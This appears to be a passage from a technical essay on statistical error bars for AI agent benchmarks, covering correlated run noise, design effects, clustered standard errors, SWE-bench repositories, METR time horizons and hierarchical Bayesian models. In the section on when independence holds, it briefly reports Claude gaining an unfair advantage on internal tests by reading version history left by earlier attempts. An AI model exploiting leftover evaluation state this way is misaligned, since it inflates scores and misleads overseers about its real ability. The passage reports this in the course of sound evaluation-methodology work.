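# Independence of measurement noise across tasks in repeated evaluations of AI agents

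## What independent noise means and what correlation does to an average score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and responding to the results. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The main result is usually an average, most often the percentage of tasks passed.

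An agent's score on a benchmark changes from one run to the next. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists further sources of variation in the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure. Evaluators therefore attach an error bar to the score. Most formulas for it assume that an agent's luck on one task carries no information about its luck on any other task in the same run.

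Independent errors mostly cancel when averaged, so the average of 500 noisy results varies far less than any single result. Errors that tend to go in the same direction cancel less, and on a long benchmark even a weak correlation between them can account for most of the average's error.

### The table of tasks by runs

A task is one item of a benchmark. A run is one pass of an agent through all the tasks, and a session is a period or batch job in which someone makes one or more runs under the same conditions. Take a made-up benchmark of four tasks and an agent that goes through it four times, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

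| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Task B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Task C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Task D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Score of the run | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |

Each row shows how dependably the agent solves one task, and each column gives the score of one run. In run 2 the agent failed both B and C. The two failures could have happened separately by chance, or a server problem during the run could have caused both, and four runs are far too few to tell which.

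A simple model puts both possibilities into symbols. Write Yᵢᵣ for the result on task i in run r, and let

Yᵢᵣ = pᵢ + sᵣ + eᵢᵣ.

Here pᵢ is the success probability of task i, averaged over all the runs and sessions that the evaluator counts as equivalent. The shared shift sᵣ is the amount by which run r raises or lowers success across the benchmark, and the remainder eᵢᵣ is noise specific to task i in run r. Run noise, the difference between a result and its expected value, is therefore sᵣ + eᵢᵣ. Both parts average to zero over many runs because pᵢ already includes any lasting effect.

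The run noise of a pass-or-fail task with pass rate pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), regardless of how much of that noise is shared with other tasks. The variance is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time, 0.09 at a 90 percent pass rate, and zero for a task that always passes or always fails. Because a shared shift leaves each task's own variance unchanged, researchers can detect it only by checking whether several tasks in a column move together.

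The average of these variances over the benchmark, v, is often small. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports values of v between about 0.01 and 0.09 for 16 models, each run five times on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode. On roughly four problems in five, a model either passed or failed all five times, and such problems add almost nothing to v. The models ran at a low sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random. A higher temperature would probably give larger values.

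### Difficulty, resemblance and shared luck

People who say that benchmark results are "correlated" can mean three different things, and only one of them breaks the independence of run noise.

Repeated runs of one task give similar results because the task's difficulty stays the same. In the table above, the agent passes task A in every run and task D in none. The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between tasks rather than from run noise. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.74 with their more detailed prompt. This large value describes agreement between runs of the same task (a row of the table), but doesn't show whether the results of different tasks in the same run (a column) vary together.

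Tasks can also resemble one another. Twenty bug reports from the same code repository call for similar knowledge, so an agent's success probabilities pᵢ on them will probably be similar. This similarity matters when generalizing to new tasks, and clustered standard errors account for it. But subtracting pᵢ from each result removes the similarity, and the remaining noise may be independent.

The shared shift is luck that several tasks have in common within a run. The noise correlation, ρ, is the average correlation between the run noise of two different tasks in the same run. The run noise is dependent if an observer who already knows every pᵢ would change their guess about task C in run 2 after learning that the agent failed task B in that run. Otherwise it is independent, however similar B and C may be.

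Measurement theorists make similar distinctions. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, splits the variance of scores into components for the model, the item and the rater. Run-to-run drift adds a component for the occasion. What counts as noise is partly a choice. A shift in performance caused by today's conditions is part of pᵢ if the target is the agent's performance under those conditions, but it is an error if the target is performance on any ordinary day.

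### Two questions about one score

How large an error bar should be depends on whether the score is meant to measure how well the agent does on exactly these tasks (the fixed-benchmark question) or how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind (the task-population question).

Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) make the same distinction. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of their guide AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" and warns that each needs its own calculation. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ordinary standard error gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on such questions in general.

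If the evaluator wants to know how well an agent performs on a fixed benchmark, only run noise matters, because the tasks don't change and differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty. Estimating performance on the wider population of tasks also involves uncertainty from which tasks were included in the benchmark. If σ² is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across tasks, this adds σ²/N to the variance of an average over N tasks.

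Mixing up the two questions produces an interval that is wrong for both. Zhou and colleagues pooled all 495 results of a model (99 problems, five runs each) as though they were separate trials. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) accepts the fixed-benchmark reading where the particular questions are themselves the goal, as in a driving test with a published question list or an attempt on famous open problems. Elsewhere, he argues, people care about an underlying ability and must account for the luck of which questions were chosen. That seems right for a leaderboard. But a developer who reruns a test suite after changing one line of the agent's software wants to know about those tasks, and has good reason to want the narrower interval,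 provided it is correct. Independence of run noise matters for both questions, but most for the fixed-benchmark one, where run noise is the only source of uncertainty.

### The variance of an average

Suppose all N tasks have the same noise variance v, and any two tasks in the same run have noise correlation ρ. The score of a run is the sum of its N results divided by N. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are N variances of size v, and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρv each. Dividing by N² gives

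Var(score) = (v/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When tasks differ in noisiness, the same expression holds with v as the average variance and ρ as the average covariance divided by v.

When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to v/N, which most error bars on fixed benchmarks use. Wang notes that adding up the variances of separate questions is correct only if the random seed acts on each question independently, as if every question had its own seed. The factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is the number by which correlation multiplies the variance of the average. Because ρ is multiplied by N − 1, a correlation too small to notice in any pair of tasks can still double that variance.

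Multiplying out the brackets shows what more tasks can and cannot do:

Var(score) = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/N.

As the number of tasks N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same, so the variance of the average score cannot fall below ρv. In the shared-shift model, the covariance between two tasks is the variance of sᵣ, so this lower limit is the variance of the shift. If a slow server lowers the agent's average score by two points today, it will do so by about the same amount whether the benchmark has 500 tasks or 50,000.

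With N = 500 and v = 0.08, the variance of the score under independence is 0.08/500 = 0.00016, and the standard deviation is 1.26 percentage points. If ρ is 0.002 instead of zero, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.002, or about 2, and the standard deviation rises to 1.79 points. The floor ρv is also 0.00016, so this correlation has the same effect as a shared shift with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, or about six tasks out of 500. A 95 percent error bar that assumes independence would extend 2.5 points to either side, when it should extend 3.5.

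With v and ρ held at these values, the length of the benchmark changes the picture as follows:

| Tasks | Standard deviation if independent (points) | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.002 (points) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.83 | 3.10 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.30 | 21.0 |

A correlation of 0.002 between tasks hardly matters on 100 tasks, but on 10,000 it makes the independence formula's error bar less than a quarter of the right width. Looking at individual pairs of tasks would not reveal the problem. A correlation estimated from R runs has a standard error of about 1/√R, so an evaluator would need about 250,000 runs to bring the standard error for one pair down to 0.002. The correlation is much easier to detect in the variance of whole-run scores, where the small covariances of all the pairs add up.

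Correlation increases the standard deviation by a smaller proportion for the task-population question. Suppose the agent's average success rate is 70 percent. For pass-or-fail tasks, the total variance per result is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.08 is run noise and 0.13 comes from differences in task difficulty. The standard deviation is 2.05 points without correlation and 2.41 with ρ = 0.002, an increase of 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the fixed-benchmark question. The increase is smaller because task sampling already accounted for a large part of the total variance.

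The error has a floor of the same form whenever many tasks share a condition. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how well agent benchmarks rank the underlying models when the scaffold, the software around the model, also varies. They proved that adding tasks shrinks only the parts of the error that vary by task and leaves the parts tied to scaffolds unchanged. For the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, they estimated that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The algebra is the same, although this floor comes from a model suiting one scaffold better than another rather than from bad days.

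Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached a similar result for prompts and for judge models, the language models that grade other models' answers. In his simulations, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate already biased by the choice of prompt and judge. This error can be harder to catch than a shift between runs, because a team that always uses the same judge repeats the same bias and sees its reruns agree.

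In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. By the formula, the standard deviation for independent tasks with that mean can be at most about 4.7 points, a value reached only if every task has the same success probability. The observed standard deviation is higher, but 23 runs can settle little about whether the tasks are independent.

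The observed spread is above the limit, but this is only weak evidence of a shared shift. At the limit, chance alone would give 23 runs a spread this large about 15 percent of the time. But real tasks nearly always differ in difficulty, which lowers the spread expected under independence below 4.7 points. With v = 0.08 it would be 2.9 points, and the excess would be hard to attribute to chance. The whole-run scores don't determine v, so we can't tell from them whether the excess comes from chance or a shared shift.

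### Averaging several runs

Evaluators often repeat a benchmark and report the mean. This reduces the error from a shift shared across tasks only to the extent that the shift is redrawn between runs.

If every run has its own shift, independent of the others, then averaging over R runs divides the whole variance by R, including the floor. In the 500-task example with ρ = 0.002, five runs reduce the standard deviation from 1.79 points to 0.80. The independence formula would give 0.57, which is too small by the same factor of 1.4 as for a single run, but the true standard deviation keeps falling as runs are added.

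If all the runs take place in one session and the shift belongs to the session, the variance of the mean is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/(NR).

More runs now reduce only the second term. Five runs give a standard deviation of 1.39 points, more than twice the 0.57 points that the independence formula gives, and further runs in that session cannot bring it below 1.26.

The obvious check, comparing runs within the session, will not reveal the problem because the session shifted all five scores by the same amount. The scores differ from one another only because of the tasks' own noise, so their standard deviation is 1.26 points, exactly what independence predicts. An evaluator can see the shift only by comparing runs from different sessions.

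Most real schedules mix the two cases. Let a be the variance of the session's shift, b the variance of the extra shift that each run has, and w the variance of a task's own noise. Then S sessions with R runs each give a mean with variance

a/S + b/(SR) + w/(NSR).

Only adding sessions reduces the first term. Ten runs spread over five days are therefore better than ten runs in one afternoon if a is above zero, and no worse if a is zero.

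### Comparing two agents

Benchmarks are usually used to find out which of two agents is better. A shift shared across tasks can badly distort this comparison if only one agent was exposed to it, but may do no harm if both were.

Suppose agents A and B work through the 500 tasks side by side, in the same session, with the same v and ρ as before. A slow server lowers both scores by the same amount, so the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard deviation of the difference is 1.79 points, practically the value under independence. If A runs on Monday and B on Thursday instead, each score has its own shift, the variances of the two scores add, and the standard deviation of the difference is 2.53 points. An evaluator who still uses the independence formula will call a difference significant at about 3.5 points, when the correct threshold is about 5. Two equally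 good agents would then appear to differ significantly about one time in six instead of one in twenty.

Hardy and colleagues state the general rule that common effects cancel from a comparison only when the things compared share the same conditions with the same weights. Advantages specific to one agent do not cancel. Suppose a slow server takes three points from an agent that gives up quickly and one point from an agent that waits longer. Two points of the shift then remain in the difference between their scores, even though both agents ran at the same hour.

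This is separate from the better-known benefit of a paired comparison, in which two agents are compared task by task on the same tasks. Pairing removes the effect of lasting differences in task difficulty. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so the luck of the task sample affects both scores alike. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models at about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Averaging many answers per problem reduces the paired figure to 1 or 2 points.

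Results can be paired by task even if the agents ran in different months. Task difficulty then cancels in the difference between their scores, but the session shifts remain. Wang's formula treats two models' random answers to a given question as independent of each other. This is correct for agents tested separately, though the error bar should also include their separate shifts. It is not strictly correct for agents tested side by side, since both answers contain the same shift. This causes little error, because the shift missing from the calculated variance of each score would have cancelled in the difference anyway.

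### Negative correlation

So far ρ has been positive. It can also be negative, and then error bars come out too wide.

The simplest way negative correlation can arise is through a fixed budget of money or computing time for the whole run. If an agent happens to solve some tasks quickly, it has more left for the remaining tasks, which creates positive correlation. But a long, eventually successful attempt at one task leaves less for the others. If the second effect is stronger, success on one task tends to go with failure on others, and the total varies less than it would if the tasks were independent. With 500 tasks, v = 0.08 and ρ = −0.001, the standard deviation falls from 1.26 points to 0.90. In the extreme case, a grader that always passed the best 350 of 500 answers would give the same score on every run.

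A variance cannot be negative, so ρ cannot go below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.002 for 500 tasks. Positive correlation has no such narrow bound. The shared-shift model cannot produce a negative ρ, because a common shift moves all task scores in the same direction. Competition between tasks needs a separate model. An error bar that is too wide seems a more forgivable mistake than one that is too narrow, but it may lead a developer to pay for more runs than the question needs or to dismiss a real improvement as luck.

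### When the assumption is safe

Independence of run noise follows from the way an evaluation is carried out. Five conditions together make it a reasonable assumption:

- Each task gets its own random draws. Wang points out that this holds for the seeds with which a finished model generates its answers and fails for the seeds of training, since one training run produces one model that then answers every question. The independence formula thus covers reruns of a model, and not retrained copies of it.
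- Each task starts in a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company's engineers, warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can cause correlated failures. Attempts that fail because of the same memory limit "are not independent", in the engineers' words.
- The model service and the machines stay the same, or vary separately for each task. Zhou and colleagues name caching and drift on the provider's side as things that would break their own model of independent runs. The possible effect is not small: in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the engineers report a gap of 6 points between the best- and worst-resourced setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.
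- Nothing carries over from one task or run to the next. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude, the company's model, gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left behind. Memory raises the same problem, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, observe that an agent which retains state is not the same test object from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.
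- The grader does not drift as a whole. A judge model that is a little stricter today lowers every task it marks.

Random grading alone does not violate the last condition. LiveMCPBench's default grader writes new marking criteria for every task on every run, and Vaghasiya and colleagues rightly criticize the resulting instability. But because the grader writes the criteria separately for each task, their harshness on one task need not be related to their harshness on the next. If it is unrelated, the grader adds to v but not to ρ. Only a change in the grader's general severity would act as a shared shift.

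Violating one of these conditions can also be harmless. A common cause affects the average score only if it varies between runs and, on balance, moves success probabilities in one direction. If a disturbance of size zᵣ changes the success probability of task i by aᵢzᵣ, the run's expected score changes by zᵣ times the average of the aᵢ. For example, in a benchmark of 500 tasks, a shorter time limit that lowers the success probability of 50 long tasks by 20 points each lowers the expected score by 2 points. If a disturbance instead lowered the success probability of 50 tasks by 20 points each and raised that of another 50 by the same amount, the results would still depend on a common cause, but the expected score would not change.

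The size of a tolerable shift follows from the variance formula. If the shift's standard deviation is a third of the standard deviation due to independent noise, the error bar widens by about 5 percent, which few people would mind. In the 500-task example, that limit is 0.42 points, or about two tasks. With 10,000 tasks and the same noise per task, it is less than 0.1 points.

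## Tasks drawn from the same source: clustered standard errors

Benchmark builders often take many tasks from one source, such as a code repository, a passage of text or a template filled in with different numbers. Tasks from the same source form a cluster, and an agent's success probabilities tend to be similar within a cluster. A benchmark with many tasks from few repositories therefore gives a less certain answer to the task-population question than its number of tasks suggests, even if run noise is independent.

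Social scientists developed the usual correction, the clustered standard error, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted it to language models.

### Miller's formula

Let yᵢ be the agent's score on task i and ȳ the mean over all N tasks. If the agent has run several times, yᵢ is its average on that task. The ordinary standard error treats the tasks as independent draws:

SE²(ordinary) = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (N(N − 1)).

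Miller's version adds a term for tasks that share a cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j from the same cluster. Each of these cross-products is positive when both tasks score above the mean or both score below it, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If tasks in a cluster agree no more than tasks from different clusters do, the cross-products roughly cancel. If they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as a single observation.

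The formula comes from the same expansion that gave the variance of an average in terms of ρ, but it leaves out pairs of tasks from different clusters because Miller assumes that the clusters are independent of one another.

Suppose an agent attempts twelve tasks from three repositories and passes six. The mean score is 0.5, so each task deviates from it by +0.5 if the agent passed and −0.5 if it failed.

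| Repository | Results | Sum of cross-products |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +3 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +3 |

Four tasks form twelve ordered pairs. Each pair that agrees contributes 0.25, and each pair that disagrees contributes −0.25. In A and C every pair agrees, which gives 3 for each. In B four pairs agree and eight disagree, which gives −1. The ordinary standard error is the square root of 3/(12 × 11), or 15.1 percentage points. The cross-products total 5, which adds 5/144 to the squared standard error and raises the standard error to 24.0 points, about 1.6 times the ordinary one.

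If the agent had instead passed two tasks in each repository, all three sums would be −1 and the clustered standard error would drop to 4.4 points, which is implausibly small for twelve tasks. With only three clusters, the formula's result depends too much on how passes and failures happen to be distributed among them.

### How much clustering matters

Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare the two standard errors on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in which each cluster is one problem translated into several languages. The last column below gives γ, the correlation between the scores of two tasks in the same cluster, calculated from his ratios. Unlike the noise correlation ρ, γ includes lasting similarities in difficulty. The calculation uses the design effect for equal clusters of m tasks, 1 + (m − 1)γ,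 so the values of γ are approximate because real clusters vary in size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 unrelated ones. The clustering correction hardly matters on RACE-H, because each passage has only three or four questions and their scores are weakly correlated.

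Code repositories are closer to RACE-H than to DROP. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. In the median submission, differences between repositories accounted for 3.4 percent of the variance in results. With γ = 0.034, ten tasks from one repository provide about as much information as 7.7 tasks from different repositories. For mathematics problems generated from a common template, Qiu estimated γ at 0.74, so ten variants provide about as much information as 1.3 separate problems.

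Whether to cluster depends on what would change if someone rebuilt the benchmark. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, recommends clustering on "the unit of randomization", such as the passage of text. If a new version of SWE-bench Verified would draw new tasks from the same repositories in the same proportions, the differences between repositories would stay fixed and add no uncertainty. They would add uncertainty only if the new version used other repositories. For the fixed-benchmark question, a clustered standard error will normally be too large.

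Qiu shows how easily an analyst can cluster on the wrong label. The competition problems in MATH-500 have no known sources, so he grouped them by subject and difficulty level. When he drew samples from 12 of the 35 groups at a time, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the right value only 58 percent of the time, as if the problems were strongly clustered. When he kept the mix of groups fixed, the figure rose to 99 percent. The extra variance came from changes in the mix, so an evaluator who keeps the mix constant doesn't need to correct for it.

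### A shift that hits every cluster

The clustered standard error includes run noise shared within a cluster. If a faulty software image makes all the tasks from one repository fail in the same run, their deviations are all negative, which increases the cross-products and therefore the standard error.

The clustered standard error leaves out a shift that affects all the clusters. Suppose a slow server lowers the expected score on every task by two points. The mean also falls by two points, so the deviations yᵢ − ȳ stay about the same, and so does the standard error. Larger clusters don't help. If an evaluator puts the whole benchmark into one cluster, the deviations add up to zero and the formula returns a standard error close to zero. A single run doesn't contain the information needed to estimate such a shift.

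How much this matters depends on the size of the other errors. In the earlier 500-task example, the shared shift has a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If the clustered standard error is 3 points, the correct standard error is 3.25 points, only 8 percent more.

Comparisons between agents are more vulnerable to day-to-day shifts in scores. Miller's paired version of the clustered standard error applies the same cross-products to the differences between two agents' scores on each task. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models, so pairing can reduce the standard error substantially. But if the paired standard error falls to 2 points and the agents ran on different days, the separate shifts in their scores raise the true error to 2.7 points.

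### Repositories in SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, which contribute very unequal numbers of tasks. By Qiu's counts, ten repositories have at least 5 tasks, nine have at least 10 and seven have at least 20. Only Django, SymPy and Sphinx have 40 or more. Sphinx has 44, so these counts imply that Django and SymPy together supply at least 245 tasks, about half the benchmark.

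Qiu drew many samples of 40 tasks from each submission's results and checked how closely the sample scores matched the submission's score on all 500. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for random samples and 9.0 when all 40 tasks came from two repositories, so a two-repository sample was about as informative as 26 random tasks. Samples with five tasks from each of eight repositories did slightly better than random ones, because they nearly always included every large repository.

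Adjusting for clustering after sampling worked badly. Qiu resampled whole repositories from each sample, a method similar to Miller's formula, and checked how often the 95 percent intervals contained the submission's full score. The intervals contained it 91 percent of the time with eight repositories, 82 percent with four and 53 percent with two. With one repository they never did, because resampling it returns the same score every time and the interval has no width.

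Qiu's remedy is to take γ from earlier submissions and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of 1 + (m − 1)γ. On the samples from few repositories, this brought the interval's success rate back to 94 or 95 percent. Using three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten. However, this γ is only a typical value, and individual submissions ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90 percent. Much of γ also reflects task difficulty, since its median fell to 0.012 when Qiu compared tasks that were about equally hard for other submissions.

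These results do not show whether SWE-bench runs contain a shared shift. All the samples for a submission came from one completed run, so any shift in that run affected the samples and the full score alike.

### METR's task families

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports time horizons instead of average scores. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, and the measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still listed this version as current in mid-2026.

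METR (2026) explains in a review of its modelling assumptions that the estimate comes from a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws families with replacement, then tasks within each of those families, then attempts at each of those tasks. Each repetition recomputes the weights and refits the curve, and the spread of time horizons across many repetitions gives the interval. Like Miller's formula, this method allows for similarity within families and treats the families as independent.

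The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, one that often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

Even whole task families may be too small to use as clusters. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. METR's labels appear to put each of these tasks in its own family, so the bootstrap draws them separately, even though Opus 4.6 improved on all four at once.

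The bootstrap also cannot reproduce a shift shared across tasks, because it draws the attempts at each task separately and so breaks any link between tasks that the agent attempted at the same time. METR launches six runs per task and says that the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, though restarts usually make them take longer. Resampling cannot reveal a shift that all these runs share.

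METR faced a related problem when it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect. It reran five models on the old suite, and every new time horizon fell within the old confidence interval. METR notes that this is weak reassurance, because intervals that allow for new task families and new tasks overstate the variation between runs of the same tasks. In a more sensitive paired comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, although only three individual tasks showed a significant difference.

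METR concludes that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the software around them. That is plausible, but the test treats the differences on separate tasks as independent. A shift between the two sets of runs, such as a change at the model provider, could have produced the same result. On the new suite, the gap for o3 nearly disappeared, with a time horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. Repeating both setups in several sessions would help separate the effect of the software from changes between sessions.

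### Small samples and few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested standard error formulas on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The usual formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution. This approximation can fail badly on benchmarks for advanced agents, which often have only tens of tasks. For example, if an agent passes all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

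For independent tasks, they recommend two simple replacements. The Wilson interval contains the success rates under which the observed result would not be surprising, and it doesn't shrink to zero width when every task succeeds. The Bayesian alternative assumes at first that all success rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. With as few as three tasks, both intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated coverage. Ordinary intervals and the bootstrap contained it too rarely.

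For clustered tasks they simulated 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each. Miller's formula also produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few clusters. The only method that kept its coverage at every size was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster. In this model θ is the agent's overall success rate, and a number d controls how closely the clusters' own rates gather around it. The program works as follows:

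1. It draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their assumed starting distributions.
2. It weights each pair by how probable that pair makes the observed number of passes in every cluster.
3. It resamples the values of θ according to these weights, and the middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

The test favoured this model because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model that they then fitted. Coverage stayed close to ideal when they tried other distributions of θ, but they always drew d from the distribution that the model assumes, which implies strong clustering. The correlation within a cluster is 1/(d + 1), which averages about 0.6 under that distribution. That suits several questions about one passage. For SWE-bench repositories, a correlation of 0.034 requires a d of about 28, and the assumed distribution gives values that high a probability below one in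 a trillion. If the published code is applied to repositories, the intervals will probably be too wide unless the user first chooses a distribution that allows weak clustering.

### Giving each group its own effect

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES (2025) extends this approach to evaluations with several levels of grouping. It is a framework and software package for hierarchical Bayesian models, meant in particular for costly agent evaluations with few results. A simple model of this type describes the success probability p of an agent on task i in group c by

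log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + u_c + tᵢ.

Here μ is the agent's general level, u_c is the effect of the group and tᵢ is the effect of the task. Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever values the effects take. The model assumes that the group effects come from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data.

As a result, the estimate for a small group relies heavily on results from the other groups. On the ordinary percentage scale, the estimate for a group of n tasks moves from the overall average toward the group's own average by a fraction of roughly nγ/(1 + (n − 1)γ). Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified and both tasks from a repository that has only two. With γ = 0.034, the fraction is 0.07, so the estimate for that repository is about 63 percent instead of 100. For Sphinx, with 44 tasks, the fraction is 0.61, so the estimate depends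 mostly on Sphinx's own results.

An analyst can add an effect for each run or session to the same equation. The variance of these effects then measures the shared shift on the log-odds scale, but estimating it requires data from several runs or sessions. With only one, the run's effect can't be separated from the agent's general level μ because the two always appear as a sum. With two or three, the estimated size of the shift depends heavily on the distribution the analyst assumed for it.

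## Benchmarks that add up the noise of separate tasks

Benchmark builders who run every task a few times often estimate the error bar from the variance of each task's score between runs. They add up these variances and divide by the square of the number of tasks. Two or three runs are enough, and the estimate is far steadier than one based on the spread of the whole-run scores. But the calculation assumes that run noise is independent across tasks, and its result doesn't show whether this is true.

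### Two benchmarks from autumn 2026

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSciBench*, tested agents that revise their own memory, tools or code as they gain experience. Each of four agent systems practised on one set of scientific data tasks. The researchers then froze it and compared it with its original state on 20 new modelling tasks, with up to three runs per task. For a task with nᵢ runs whose scores have sample variance sᵢ², their standard error of the average over N tasks is

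SE = (1/N) √(Σ sᵢ²/nᵢ).

If a task has only one valid run, they fill in the average variance of the same system's other tasks in that scientific field.

Whether a change counts as real depends on these standard errors. One system, EvoScientist, scored 0.5053 before practising on data-analysis tasks and 0.5090 afterwards, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. Xu and colleagues judged the change to be within test variation, and it is only about half its standard error. Another system, HyperAgents, practised on modelling tasks and fell from 0.4993 to 0.4841 on the five life-science tasks. That drop looks real because it is 3.4 times its standard error.

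The drop is less certain if scores vary between sessions. Suppose the original and evolved states each ran in their own session, and each session shifted the scores on all five tasks together. A shift with a standard deviation of 0.0045, less than half a point on a 100-point scale, would reduce the drop's significance to the usual threshold.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, use the same sum for 20 text games with hidden rules. An agent plays each game in three separate trials of five or ten episodes, and it may carry what it learns from one episode to the next but not between trials. Episodes within a trial therefore depend on one another, but this does not invalidate the calculation, which treats each trial as a single measurement. If game g has weight aᵍ and standard deviation sᵍ across its trials, the standard deviation of the benchmark score is √(Σ aᵍ²sᵍ²).

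Li and colleagues state that the formula gives the standard deviation of a score made from one trial per game "under independent runs across games". They warn that this is not the standard error of their published three-trial averages. Claude Opus 5.5 has an average peak score of 80.1 with a standard deviation of 2.7, and GPT-6 Astra has 76.2 with 5.5. Dividing by √3 gives standard errors of 1.6 and 3.2, so the 3.9-point gap between the two models is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the gap, even if runs are independent across games.

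The published figures for parts of the benchmark show how much the overall standard deviation depends on independence. For GPT-6 Astra, the standard deviation is 7.0 points on the ten games that repeat the same situation in every episode and 8.8 on the ten that change it. Treating the two halves as independent gives the reported 5.5 points for the whole benchmark, but the figure would be 7.8 if their scores always rose and fell together.

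A modest shift shared across games, however, would widen the error bar only slightly. Five hard games carry triple weight, so the benchmark behaves like one with 15 equally weighted games, and single games are very noisy. For Claude Opus 5.5, a shared shift would need a standard deviation of about 0.9 points to widen the error bar by 5 percent.

Li and colleagues do not pair trial 1 of one game with trial 1 of another, because the numbering is arbitrary. This is sensible when each trial starts separately, but it leaves the benchmark with no whole-run scores, and so no direct way to check for noise that several games share.

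### Where the derivation uses independence

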